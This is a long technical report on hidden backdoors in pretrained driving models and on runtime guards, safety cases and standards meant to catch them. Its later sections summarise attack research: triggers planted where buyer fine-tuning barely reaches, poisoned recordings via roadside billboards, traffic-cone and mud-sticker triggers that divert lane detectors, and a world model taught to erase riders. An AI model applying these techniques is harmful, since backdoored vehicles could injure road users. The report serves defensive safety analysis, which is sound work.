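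Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that the original requirement to verify the backup in advance can be dropped if the guard checks each plan before the vehicle follows it. When a new plan fails the check, the vehicle keeps following the last one that passed. They proved that this is safe, and used it to prevent collisions between simulated F-16 aircraft whose neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands.

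In the traditional design, the backup stays in control permanently once it takes over. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) returns control to the network when it is safe, and retrains the network to correct the behaviour that caused the switch. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds a backup controller to systems built on large general-purpose models, and points out that the backup doesn't have to match the main controller's abilities. For a car that runs a model distilled from Alpamayo, the backup might only be able to slow down and stay in the lane.

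### Mobileye's rules for keeping a safe distance

On a road with other traffic, the recovery region depends on what the other drivers might do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed rules for this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three worked at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems.

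No car can guarantee that it will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in on a busy motorway can't stop its neighbours from hitting it. RSS therefore aims for a car that never causes a crash, and it expresses five rules of ordinary driving mathematically. A car should not hit another from behind or cut in recklessly. It should not assume that others will give way, and it should take care where it can't see far. If it can avoid a crash without causing another one, it must.

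For the first rule, let $v_r$ be the speed of the rear car and $v_f$ the speed of the car in front. The rear car has a response time $\rho$, during which it might still accelerate at up to $a$. After that it brakes at $b_{\min}$ or more, while the front car brakes at $b_{\max}$ at most. The smallest safe gap is

$$d_{\min}=\left[v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+,$$

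where the plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the car in front.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the limits, so the following values are only illustrative. Both cars drive at 20 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, and $a$, $b_{\min}$ and $b_{\max}$ are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The gap must be at least

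$$10+0.25+55.1-25\approx 40.4\text{ metres},$$

or about two seconds of driving. If the gap shrinks below this, the rear car must start braking within half a second and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A guard can enforce this whatever the network outputs.

The proof that this prevents rear-end crashes works by induction. Two cars can't collide before the gap becomes unsafe, and once it does, the required response leaves just enough room to stop. The car can treat each neighbour separately and obey the strictest of the resulting limits, which keeps the calculation fast. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified the rules for cars driving in the same direction and for cars approaching each other.

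The guarantee no longer holds if the front car brakes harder than assumed. At 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, it would stop in 20 metres rather than 25, and a car that had kept exactly the minimum gap could hit it. A regulator could choose a higher $b_{\max}$, but cars would then have to drive more cautiously. If the car had to treat every vehicle ahead as stationary, the gap would grow to 65.4 metres.

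### Turns that break no rule

The simplest guard limits steering without using any information about the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes a limiter for lane-keeping systems that caps how fast or how forcefully the car can steer. Engineers can verify it with established methods because it doesn't interpret images. It would probably stop the 0.8-radian turn that Costales and colleagues planted, at least at high speed. But it couldn't block a curvature of 0.005 per metre at 20 metres per second, because the car needs that command on a bend with a 200-metre radius.

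Werling and colleagues expect the driver to correct such moderate errors. This works for driver assistance, but their framework was for BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. Such a car needs a guard that can locate the lane and the other vehicles.

Even a guard with perfect knowledge of the lanes and other road users would allow a lawful turn onto the wrong road. If a trigger makes the network turn right at an empty junction where the route goes straight on, the car stays in a proper lane and keeps a safe distance from everyone. The JackZebra attack diverted simulated cars in a similar way, but it used images shown to the cars instead of a backdoor. A developer could add a rule that the car must follow its planned route, but the guard would then need exceptions for closed roads and detours. Its guarantee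 would still cover only the kinds of harm written into its rules.

### What the guard can see

In the lane example, the proof assumed that the guard's estimate of the middle of the lane was correct. If the estimate is 30 centimetres off in the wrong direction, the backup stops the drift at 1.1 metres instead of 0.8. A car 1.8 metres wide would then be 25 centimetres over the line of a 3.5-metre lane, even though the guard's software had worked exactly as its engineers had proved it would.

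Chow and colleagues want a guard for cars to be simple enough to verify, to intervene only when necessary, and to prevent crashes in a wide range of normal conditions. They argue that a conventional guard can't have all three properties, because the last two require sophisticated perception, which nobody can verify. They consider this the main obstacle to guards for cars. Automatic emergency braking is simple but may brake too late. RSS can have the last two properties, but it has to get the positions of other road users from the car's full perception system.

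With an untrusted model, the guard and the steering network may also fail together. Suppose both get their image features from the same downloaded encoder, and a trigger makes a straight road look like a left-hand bend. The network steers left, and the guard registers the car as following its lane. *The Safety Shell* (2023), which compares safety architectures, lists a similar risk for one existing design, whose developers might not keep the main and safety perception systems separate enough.

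Using several kinds of sensor helps if their failures are independent. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes for a pedestrian when at least two of its three sensors detect one. If the sensors miss a pedestrian with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the vote fails with probability

$$p_1p_2+p_1p_3+p_2p_3-2p_1p_2p_3.$$

In their example, a test with 1,000 pedestrians gives estimated miss rates of roughly 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 for the three sensors, and the vote fails about once in 90,000 encounters. If the first sensor is a camera with a backdoored network that misses every pedestrian while the trigger is in view, $p_1$ becomes 1 and the failure rate rises to about one in 200. If the networks behind two of the sensors had the same backdoor, the vote would always fail while the trigger was in view.

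The guard can avoid sharing weights and data with the main network by using perception that involves no learning. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a car with an AI perception path and an independent fallback path of simpler, conventional algorithms. A backdoor in the main network's weights couldn't affect the fallback path, though simple algorithms recognise less of what is on the road.

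Chow and colleagues propose that the main system should instead have to prove to the guard that its planned action is safe. To continue straight ahead, it must submit laser measurements showing that the lane is clear. The sensor signs each measurement digitally, so the main system can select measurements but can't invent them. The guard only checks that the submitted measurements cover the width of the lane densely enough, which is much easier than interpreting the whole scene. In snow, for example, the main system can leave out reflections from snowflakes, and the guard doesn't need to recognise snow.

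The team tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, using confetti to simulate snow. The approach suits an untrusted network well because it assumes that the main system might be malicious. But a network like PilotNet outputs only a steering command, so a developer would need another program to collect the evidence. Another limitation is that laser measurements can show that a lane is empty but not that the traffic light is green.

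### What companies have put in their cars

Halos is NVIDIA's collection of safety hardware, software and services. A diagram of it in NVIDIA (2025) resembles Simplex. An end-to-end model and a conventional system with separate perception, prediction and planning run side by side, and guardrails choose between the end-to-end plan and a fallback. In June 2026, NVIDIA described these guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions, including automatic emergency braking.

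Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the Mercedes-Benz CLA has this two-part design, and that using Alpamayo models with the conventional part adds a layer of protection. eeNews Europe's *Mercedes-Benz and NVIDIA launch autonomous S-Class* describes the same design in a car meant for future robotaxi services. NVIDIA doesn't present Alpamayo as safe enough on its own, so its position is close to that of the safety engineers.

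These documents explain the design but give no results for the guard itself, such as how often it overruled the network or failed to do so when it should have. The 2025 brief lists more than 22,000 safety monitors and two million tests a day, which measure effort rather than results. Some outside evidence about the whole car comes from Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, which named the CLA its best performer of 2025 after tests that included emergency braking and lane keeping. But Euro NCAP did not test how the car performs with a backdoored network.

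Waymo, which runs robotaxis in several American cities, also checks its main system's plans. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate validation layer that compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws. Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate.

Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but the layer is AI-based, unlike the small, provable checker of the Simplex design. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the same foundation model generates the car's paths and the signals for validating them. The path generator and the validation layer may therefore share weights and training data. This would matter more for a carmaker that copied the design with a downloaded model than for Waymo, which trains its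 own driving models.

Waymo also has far more experience on the road. Over more than 100 million miles, it reports less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers. This is good evidence that the whole system handles ordinary traffic well, but it doesn't show how much the validation layer contributes.

Mobileye's design depends most explicitly on independence. It divides perception into one system that uses cameras and another that uses radar and lasers. The design can't rely on a majority vote for decisions that aren't a simple yes or no, such as where the lane runs, because three systems may give three different answers. Instead, one system proposes a path, a second checks whether the path is valid, and a third supplies an alternative if it isn't.

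This arrangement can fail only if at least two of the three systems are wrong. If each is wrong with probability $\epsilon$, independently of the others, the chance of failure is at most $3\epsilon^2$, or three in a million when $\epsilon$ is one in 1,000. Mobileye's slides include the independence condition, which a backdoor in a component shared by two of the systems would violate.

Mobileye's stated goal is that its driving decisions never cause an accident, which it calls "zero events". RSS supports this goal only when perception is correct, and Mobileye measures perception errors separately. In March 2026 the German inspection company TÜV SÜD recommended Mobileye's safety management system after a year-long review. According to Mobileye (2026), the review covered processes, policies and responsibilities, so it didn't test how well the guard works.

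### Argued evidence in place of proof

Nobody can prove that a complete car is safe on open roads, so companies write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. For a car with a guard, a company might argue that the rules prevent the crashes that matter, that the guard's software follows those rules, that the guard's perception is accurate enough, and that the network can't interfere with the guard. Engineers may be able to prove that the software follows the rules, but they need tests and expert judgement for most of the rest.

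*NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues, uses the $3/n$ rule for tests without a failure to calculate how much driving the statistical part of a safety evaluation requires. To show that a failure happens at most once in 20,000 hours, a company needs about 60,000 hours without one. For fatal crashes, the usual target is one in 10 to 100 million hours. Showing that would take far more driving than any test fleet can do, so companies must rely heavily on simulation. Neither road tests nor simulations are likely to include an attacker's trigger.

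ISO 26262, the main standard for safety-related electronics in cars, is one of several standards that guide these arguments. It covers faults in hardware and software. Werling and colleagues point out that it assumes the specification is already safe and expects developers to fix every error they find. Perception networks always make some errors, so they fit this approach badly. The standard has no specific requirements for training data or pretrained weights. A carmaker could try to treat downloaded weights as reused software, but it would need a precise specification to check them against.

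ISO/PAS 8800 adapts this standard and a related one, ISO 21448, to AI. It focuses less on program code and more on data and tools. Under it, developers set requirements for their datasets and check that the data meets them. This is difficult with a pretrained model whose supplier has kept most of the data private, as NVIDIA has with Alpamayo. Werling and colleagues also criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that the AI component's acceptable error rate has already been determined.

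UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is based on the safety case. It lists topics that the safety case must address, including machine learning and off-the-shelf components, but doesn't prescribe a technology or a pass mark. A developer would thus have to justify using a downloaded model, but could choose what evidence to offer.

The United Nations body for vehicle rules took a similar approach when it adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. According to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, the regulation is UN Regulation 185 and covers vehicles from light four-wheelers to buses and heavy trucks. It applies to automated driving systems, so it does not cover a steering network that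 only assists a human driver.

Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reported that the January draft required an automated driving system to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver". According to UN News (2026), manufacturers must submit to audits of their safety management and show that their simulators are credible. GlobalAutoRegs records that Japan's representative said during the negotiations that the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Its summary of the draft guidance lists simulation, safety cases and incident reporting among the topics, but no separate requirements for training data or pretrained models.

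An assessor could still ask about both, because a safety case has to justify its assumptions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists objections that can defeat the argument for a guard, including a common cause that makes several parts fail at once and a failure to consider how security affects safety. A carmaker that used a downloaded encoder in both the network and the guard would have to answer both objections. The most convincing answer would be to give the guard its own perception.

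## Does a hidden behaviour survive the buyer's own training?

Sceptics doubt that a backdoor in a downloaded driving model would survive to the road, because carmakers are likely to fine-tune and distill the model first. If such training reliably removed backdoors, work that buyers have to do anyway would protect them. Others reply that a malicious supplier can plan for the buyer's training.

### Why clean data can leave a backdoor in place

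Fine-tuning changes a weight only if the new examples give it a reason to. Suppose the last layer of a steering network multiplies the value $h_j$ of each neuron by a weight $w_j$ and adds up the results. For an image $x$ with the correct command $y$, training changes $w_j$ in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_j}\bigl(f(x)-y\bigr)^2=2\,\bigl(f(x)-y\bigr)\,h_j.$$

Suppose one neuron's value, $h_j$, is 1 when the attacker's sticker is in view and 0 otherwise, and its weight is 0.005. The sticker never appears in clean data, so $h_j$ is 0 for every image and the weight stays at 0.005 however long the buyer trains. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, but with a learning rate and a decay setting of 0.0001 each, 10,000 steps would shrink this weight by only 0.01 percent.

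Real backdoors usually share neurons with the network's other functions. If those neurons also help with ordinary driving, fine-tuning changes them, which also changes the network's response to the sticker. Whether the backdoor survives therefore depends on how much it relies on neurons that the new data activates.

Whether a hidden behaviour survives also depends on which layers the buyer trains. Developers with little data often freeze the early layers and train only the later ones. If a trigger makes the frozen layers produce the features of a left-hand bend, it will still do so after this training. The better the buyer teaches the later layers to handle such bends, the more reliably the trigger turns the car left.

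### New final layers for road signs and faces

*BadNets* (2017) describes an early test of whether a backdoor survives retraining. The team trained a network to find and classify US traffic signs, with a backdoor that made it mislabel signs that had a yellow square on them, about the size of a Post-it note. The network labelled only 1.3 percent of these signs correctly. The team then acted as the buyer, keeping the convolutional layers and retraining the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean images of Swedish signs.

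The resulting network correctly labelled 74.9 percent of ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6 percent of signs with the square. A network built the same way from a US network without the backdoor scored 72.7 and 70.2 percent, respectively. Retraining had therefore removed most, but not all, of the backdoor's effect.

An attacker can compensate for this loss. The team had found groups of neurons that responded only to the square, so it multiplied the weights leading into them by 20 before the retraining. Accuracy on Swedish signs with the square then fell to 45.1 percent, but accuracy on ordinary signs also fell, to 68.3 percent.

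Liu and colleagues, who planted the billboard backdoor in a driving simulator, ran a similar test on a backdoored network that estimated people's ages from their faces. They retrained its last two layers to recognise gender. The retrained network was right 76.2 percent of the time on normal photographs and 56.0 percent with the trigger, which is not much better than guessing between two answers. A clean network was right 76.7 percent of the time on normal photographs and 74.8 percent with the trigger.

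In both experiments the buyer's new labels replaced the old ones, so the attacker could cause errors but not choose which ones. An attacker wouldn't face this limit with a steering network, because a curvature of 0.005 means the same right-hand bend before and after fine-tuning.

An attacker can sometimes choose which wrong label a network gives, even when the buyer retrains it with new labels. *Regula Sub-rosa* (2019) tested this on a network for German traffic signs. The researchers picked a US sign that the network had no label for. Using 50 images of that sign, they designed a small square trigger and trained the network so that any image with the trigger produced the US sign's features at the sixth of its eight layers. To simulate a buyer, they then retrained the last two layers on clean US signs. The trigger worked on every test image, and accuracy on ordinary signs was 85.6 percent,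 compared with 84.7 percent when the starting network was clean. The attack also worked every time when the researchers used their own smartphone pictures of stop signs.

### Retraining the earlier layers

*Regula Sub-rosa* also has one of the clearest results in the buyer's favour. The team planted a backdoor at the 14th layer of a 16-layer face-recognition network. When the buyer retrained any layer before the 14th, the trigger's success rate dropped from 100 percent to zero. The team mostly failed to plant backdoors in much earlier layers, but thought an attacker with more data and computing power might succeed.

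In that experiment, the buyer had a fixed set of about 6,000 photographs, and training more layers as a defence made the network less accurate. A carmaker with millions of its own images is much better placed to retrain the whole network. It should be wary of a supplier's advice about which layers to freeze, because the attack relies on published advice of this kind to protect the backdoor.

Changing the task can defeat many backdoors. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-trained Trojan Attacks for Visual Recognition*, planted seven older kinds of backdoor in an image classifier, and the backdoors worked on 82 to 100 percent of images. The team then used the classifier as the frozen first part of an object detector and trained only the new layers. In the detector, the backdoors worked at most 9 percent of the time, and most hardly worked at all. They had linked the label to the trigger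 together with the rest of the picture, whereas a detector classifies small regions of it.

The team designed its own attack for this change. It gave the trigger the texture of the target object, a banana, and trained the classifier on images of the trigger alone on a white background. The attack succeeded 100 percent of the time in the classifier and 88.2 percent in the detector, which drew a box around the trigger and labelled it a banana. The attack also carried over to a network that outlines objects pixel by pixel, where it succeeded 89 to almost 100 percent of the time for four target objects.

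These high rates depended on the buyer not training the pretrained part. When the buyer also trained the last one, two or three of that part's five stages, the success rate in the detector fell below 20 percent after six passes through the data. Liu, Zhang and colleagues concluded that fully fine-tuning the pretrained part can remove the backdoor. That goes somewhat further than their experiment, in which the first two stages were always frozen and the trigger still worked some of the time.

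They also tried the attack on KITTI, a public collection of driving recordings. In two systems that locate vehicles in three dimensions from camera images, the trigger produced a false car 11.9 and 10.4 percent of the time. Both backdoored systems were less accurate on ordinary images than their clean versions, so a careful buyer might have rejected them. The backdoor did much worse in this test than in the one with bananas, which is less like driving.

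### Models that output movements

The strongest evidence that a hidden behaviour survives the buyer's training comes from robot arms. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, the same broad type as Alpamayo. They first fine-tuned clean models on several tasks and measured how much each part changed in its weights, the weights that mattered most to the error, and its outputs. The image-processing and language parts changed 100 to 1,000 times less than the parts that produce movements and read the arm's own position.

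The team then planted a backdoor only in the parts that barely changed. The trigger was an ordinary object, such as a blue mug, and the poisoned demonstrations paired it with harmful movements. Afterwards, the team fine-tuned the models on clean demonstrations, as a buyer would. The table compares the results with those of BadVLA, an earlier attack on the same type of model.

| Model or test | BadVLA after clean fine-tuning | New attack after clean fine-tuning |
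|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated | 31.7% | 95.3% |
| π0.5, simulated | 45.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, simulated | 39.4% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA on a physical arm | 36.6% | 79.8% |

A plain BadNets-style data-poisoning attack scored only 7.8 percent on OpenVLA. The backdoor's location in the model mattered most. The team's own backdoor scored 42.2 percent after fine-tuning when it was spread over the whole model, but 10.8 percent when it was confined to the parts that fine-tuning changes most. A supplier who doesn't plan for fine-tuning will probably lose most of the backdoor, but one who simulates the buyer's training beforehand can keep it.

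The scores are high when the robot fails its tasks with the mug in view and succeeds without it, so they don't measure whether the arm still made the exact movement the attacker wanted. In an example the team plotted, fine-tuning had partly corrected the arm's path. The physical test was also difficult for a model with no hidden behaviour, which completed only 29 percent of its tasks.

The image-processing and language parts may not stay stable under every kind of fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation, a popular way to save memory, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. A carmaker that instead trains every weight for a long time could change these parts much more, and a backdoor in them might not last. Alpamayo divides the work among its parts in a similar way, so a supplier could try the same method on it, but we can't infer the success rate for a car from a result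 on a robot arm.

### When the new data carries the attack

In all of these tests, the buyer's data is clean. Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Bait and Switch*, instead started with a network that had no hidden behaviour and poisoned the data used to update it. Their network, which recognises the colour of traffic lights, was 99.6 percent accurate in one simulated town but 65.5 percent accurate in another, where the lights were different. Retraining on clean data from the second town raised its accuracy there to 98.3 percent.

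The attacker in this scenario puts electronic billboards beside some of the traffic lights. While the developer's car records training data, the billboards show a dog, a cat or a fish, depending on the colour of the light. Human labelers record every colour correctly, but the network learns to use the animals as evidence of the colour. Once the updated cars are on the road, the attacker changes which animal goes with which colour.

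Accuracy fell to 62 percent with billboards at 18 of the town's 37 lights. When only three lights had billboards, accuracy at those three lights was 77 percent. Moving the billboards to other lights weakened the attack somewhat but didn't stop it.

In the test with 18 billboards, accuracy at the poisoned lights fell as the developer retrained more of the network. It was 73.7 percent when about a fifth of the weights were retrained, 65.7 percent with two fifths and 62.4 percent with all of them. A carmaker that retrains every layer to remove a supplier's backdoor also gives its own recordings more influence over the network, so it would need to check those recordings for objects whose presence predicts the correct command suspiciously well.

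The experiment used a traffic-light classifier, and the attacker had to control billboards during both recording and driving. It shows that a buyer's own training can introduce a hidden behaviour even when nobody has tampered with the starting weights or the labels, but it doesn't show whether an older backdoor survives an update.

### A planner with clean labels

In the test closest to steering, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (*BadDreamer*, 2026) poisoned a driving world model, a network that predicts the next few frames of a video. They then trained a separate planner on clean data to choose a path using the world model's internal features.

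They used clips of eight frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. In the poisoned clips, they inserted an oncoming delivery rider with a yellow helmet into the first four frames and left the last four unchanged, so the world model learned that such riders vanish. Poisoned clips made up 5 percent of the clips in each pass through the data. The team then froze the world model and trained the planner on genuine driving paths.

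When the rider was visible in all four input frames, the poisoned world model predicted a future without the rider in 92.5 percent of cases, compared with 18.8 percent for a clean model. Its planner kept going when it should have slowed or yielded in 90.3 percent of cases, compared with 17.5 percent for the clean model's planner. Both errors occurred together in 86.2 percent of cases with the poisoned model and 12.5 percent with the clean one. On ordinary scenes, the planner with the poisoned model had the lower path error, so a buyer who compared the two on normal driving would have preferred it.

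This is good evidence that clean steering labels don't protect a planner that relies on a poisoned, frozen model. The exact rates are less certain, because the paper lists only 28 poisoned validation clips for the 5 percent setting. Shuai and colleagues did not retrain the poisoned world model on clean data. A buyer who did would train it on many riders who don't vanish, which might weaken the false prediction even if none of them wore a yellow helmet.

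### Distillation and compression

Distillation could protect a buyer better than fine-tuning, because the smaller student network can start from random weights instead of the untrusted model's. On images without the trigger, a backdoored teacher's commands are nearly the same as a clean one's, so such a student, if trained only on those commands, has no obvious way to learn the planted response. The experiments on signs, faces, robot arms and the driving planner did not include distillation, so their survival rates can't be applied to a distilled network.

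The protection weakens if the trigger appears in the carmaker's recordings. If the carmaker uses a million images and one in every 1,000 contains the trigger, the teacher supplies 1,000 false commands, all tied to the same object, as a malicious labeler would. An attacker could cause this by placing stickers along the recording routes or by choosing a common object as the trigger.

Objects that only resemble the trigger could have a weaker effect. In the *BadDreamer* experiment, a yellow bicycle set off both errors in 31.4 percent of cases and a rider in blue in 24.6 percent. A carmaker whose recordings contain many yellow bicycles might therefore pass on part of the behaviour without recording the trigger itself. A student that copies some of the teacher's layers to save training time could also inherit the backdoor directly.

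Compression keeps the same network but reduces the memory or computation it needs. Quantisation, one method, rounds each weight so that it takes up less memory. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, an eight-bit version has 256 possible values about 0.008 apart, so rounding moves a weight by at most 0.004. That would barely affect a backdoor that depends on a weight of 0.5. Rounding to four bits allows errors of up to 0.067 and could damage a weak backdoor, but it could damage normal steering too. The supplier can also try the common settings before releasing the model to check that the backdoor survives.

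Pruning did little to help the buyer in *Regula Sub-rosa*. The face-recognition backdoor began to weaken only after the team had removed a quarter of the neurons, and further pruning eventually reduced the network's accuracy on ordinary photographs to below 11.5 percent. Developers prune networks to compress them as well as to repair them, but a carmaker pruning for speed would stop long before accuracy fell that far.

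### A test that would settle the matter

Researchers could settle much of this dispute by planting a harmless hidden behaviour in an open driving model and tracking it through a carmaker's usual steps. For example, they could train the model to shift its planned path ten centimetres to the right when a purple square appears on a sign. They would measure the shift in the original model, then again after fine-tuning, after distillation and after compression. They would also put a clean copy through the same steps, because a network may react slightly to a purple square even without being trained to.

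Let $d$ be the average shift that the square causes. The share of the planted behaviour that survives is

$$R=\frac{d_{\text{marked, after}}-d_{\text{clean, after}}}{d_{\text{marked, before}}-d_{\text{clean, before}}}.$$

If the marked model's shift falls from 10 centimetres to 4, and the clean copy's rises from 0 to 1, then $R$ is 0.3. The researchers should report this share for each step separately, because a marker that survives full fine-tuning might still disappear in distillation.

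KE:SAI's fully open driving network would be a practical one to test first, since twenty complete runs would take less than three weeks on one machine. If the marker vanished in all twenty, it could still survive in up to 15 percent of similar runs, by the $3/n$ rule. A second test with Alpamayo would show whether the result holds for a much larger model of the kind that carmakers plan to adapt.

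The marker would have to be as persistent as a determined supplier could make it. A simple marker would probably fade, as the older backdoors did, and carmakers might wrongly conclude that their training removes every backdoor. The researchers should therefore also place markers in the parts of the network that fine-tuning changes least, as Zhou and colleagues did, and repeat the distillation with a few purple squares among the carmaker's own images.

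## Does a hidden behaviour work on a moving car?

A backdoor that survives the buyer's training may still fail to change a moving car's path. Most experiments test a network's output on a single recorded image containing the trigger. On a road, the trigger comes into view, changes size and angle, and disappears. Each steering command also changes the camera's next image, so a network that steers wrongly on one image may correct the error on the following ones.

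### How far a wrong command moves the car

Suppose that a trigger makes the network output a false curvature $c$ on a straight road. If the car drives at speed $v$ and the false command lasts for a time $t$, the car drifts sideways by about

$$y=\tfrac12\,c\,v^2t^2=\tfrac12\,c\,d^2,$$

where $d=vt$ is the distance it covers in that time. At 20 metres per second, a false curvature of 0.005 moves the car 25 centimetres in half a second and 4 metres in two seconds.

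*Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) gives typical widths of 3.7 metres for a city lane and 1.7 metres for a car, so a car in the middle of its lane has a metre to spare on each side. The car stays in its lane with the half-second error but ends up in the next lane or off the road with the two-second error.

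The drift continues after the false command ends because the car is now pointing slightly to one side. If the network then steers back just as hard, straightening the car takes as long as the error lasted and doubles the drift.

| False command lasts | Distance driven | Drift when it ends | Drift once the car is straight again |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image (1/30 s) | 0.7 m | 1 mm | 2 mm |
| 0.5 s | 10 m | 0.25 m | 0.5 m |
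| 1 s | 20 m | 1 m | 2 m |
| 2 s | 40 m | 4 m | 8 m |

With this correction, a false command has to last about 0.7 seconds before the car leaves its lane. A two-second error requires the network to recognise the trigger along 40 metres of road. A sign 50 metres away at the start is 10 metres away at the end and looks five times as wide. If the network misses the trigger in some images, its correct commands for those images reduce the drift.

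The car's controller also smooths the commands. Suppose it moves the steering a tenth of the way towards the latest command with each new image. The half-second error then causes a drift of about 10 centimetres instead of 25, and the two-second error about 3 metres instead of 4. Smoothing therefore removes a much smaller share of the drift when the trigger works for longer.

### Traffic cones and real vehicles

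The most realistic test used lane detectors, networks that find the lane boundaries in an image so that a separate controller can steer between them. If a lane detector detects a bend that isn't there, the controller may steer along it.

Han, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used two ordinary traffic cones in a particular arrangement as the trigger. They poisoned 20 to 100 of 3,626 training images (0.6 to 2.8 percent) by adding the cones and labelling the lane as running in a wrong direction. They then trained four kinds of lane detector on the data.

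On 50 test images with the cones, the detected lanes rotated the car's direction of travel by an average of 18.5 to 25.7 degrees, depending on the detector. Clean detectors were off by 0.8 to 3.1 degrees on such images. With as few as 20 poisoned images, the rotation was still 15.8 to 24.6 degrees. Without the cones, the backdoored detectors were about as accurate as the clean ones.

In a second version, the poisoned images looked normal and their labels looked correct at full size. The cones and the wrong lane appeared only when the training software shrank the images. The average rotation was between 21.3 and 34.9 degrees, so checking labels by eye would not have protected the developer.

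The team also tested the backdoors on a Baidu Apollo development car and a smaller unmanned vehicle, in a car park and on an ordinary road. In one run, the smaller vehicle misidentified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, turned left and hit the trees at the roadside. This shows that poisoned data can cause a physical collision. However, the main text doesn't give the vehicles' speeds or the number of runs, so we can't tell how often the attack would work.

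### When the light or the angle changes

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, recreated the cone trigger and tested it under different conditions. They also designed their own trigger, a patch of mud-like brown spots that could have any shape and appear anywhere in the image. For each trigger, they poisoned 10 percent of the training images so that the detector would shift every lane 60 pixels to the side.

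The score is the percentage of lane points that the detector put within 20 pixels of where the attacker wanted them. The table gives the range across four detectors.

| Change to the trigger or scene | Cones | Mud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89–96 | 87–96 |
| Trigger in a different position | 55–61 | 71–88 |
| Trigger seen from a different angle | 58–64 | 86–96 |
| Trigger at a different size | 77–94 | 70–95 |
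| Bright sunlight | 51–56 | 85–96 |

The cones did even worse than these figures suggest, because a score in the low fifties probably means that the backdoor did nothing. In one detector, a different trigger scored about 53 percent under every condition, including the one it was trained on. The cones worked well only when the scene closely matched the poisoned images, but on a real road the position and viewing angle change continuously as the car approaches.

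The mud trigger shows that an attacker can plan for these changes. Zhang and colleagues tested it on a small robot car that drove along a straight indoor track at 1 kilometre per hour, and counted a success whenever the car left its lane. The car left its lane in 4 of 60 runs on the clean track, 55 of 60 with mud-patterned stickers on the road, and 49 of 60 with dirt on the camera lens.

The control runs make this the best-documented test on a physical vehicle, but they all used the backdoored detector. The team doesn't report how a clean detector performed with the stickers or the dirty lens, either of which might cause errors in it too.

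The robot car's low speed matters more for the controller than for the geometry, because the drift depends on the distance over which the trigger works. If the steering takes 0.2 seconds to respond, the robot car travels about 6 centimetres in that time, while a car at 20 metres per second travels 4 metres. The robot car also takes many more pictures of each sticker than a faster car would. Dirt on the lens moves with the camera, so that trigger stays in the picture at any speed.

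### Other vehicles as the trigger

Another car can stay in view much longer than a roadside object. JackZebra relied on this to divert simulated cars from outside, by showing images on the vehicle in front. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, planted a backdoor that reacts to the movements of other vehicles, such as two cars passing at the same time, one on each side.

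The team attacked driving agents that learn by offline reinforcement learning, which means they train only on recorded drives in which each action has a score. The team poisoned 10 percent of the recordings so that the agent would suddenly turn left or brake when it observed the chosen manoeuvre. It then tested the agents in a closed loop in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, with 100 runs for each result.

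When two cars passed together as the trigger, the main agent failed to reach its destination in every run on easy, medium and hard roads. Without the trigger, it failed in 0, 15 and 33 percent of runs, compared with 0, 23 and 18 percent for a clean agent. With a more complicated trigger, in which one car brakes while another overtakes, the main agent failed in 90, 73 and 56 percent of runs. The main results don't include a clean agent among the same passing cars, so they don't show how many failures the manoeuvres alone would cause.

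One agent learned simply by imitating the recorded driver, as PilotNet does. On the three kinds of road, it failed in 90, 71 and 31 percent of runs with the trigger, compared with 33, 45 and 35 percent without it. On the third and hardest kind, the trigger didn't make the agent fail more often, but the agent's average distance from a clean agent's path rose nearly twelvefold.

Harmless traffic could easily set off a simple version of the backdoor. On the medium and hard roads, manoeuvres that resembled the trigger caused failures in 78 to 100 percent of runs. Adding examples of similar manoeuvres with correct driving reduced this to between 9 and 13 percent. A developer would probably notice the simple version in ordinary closed-loop tests but could miss the refined one.

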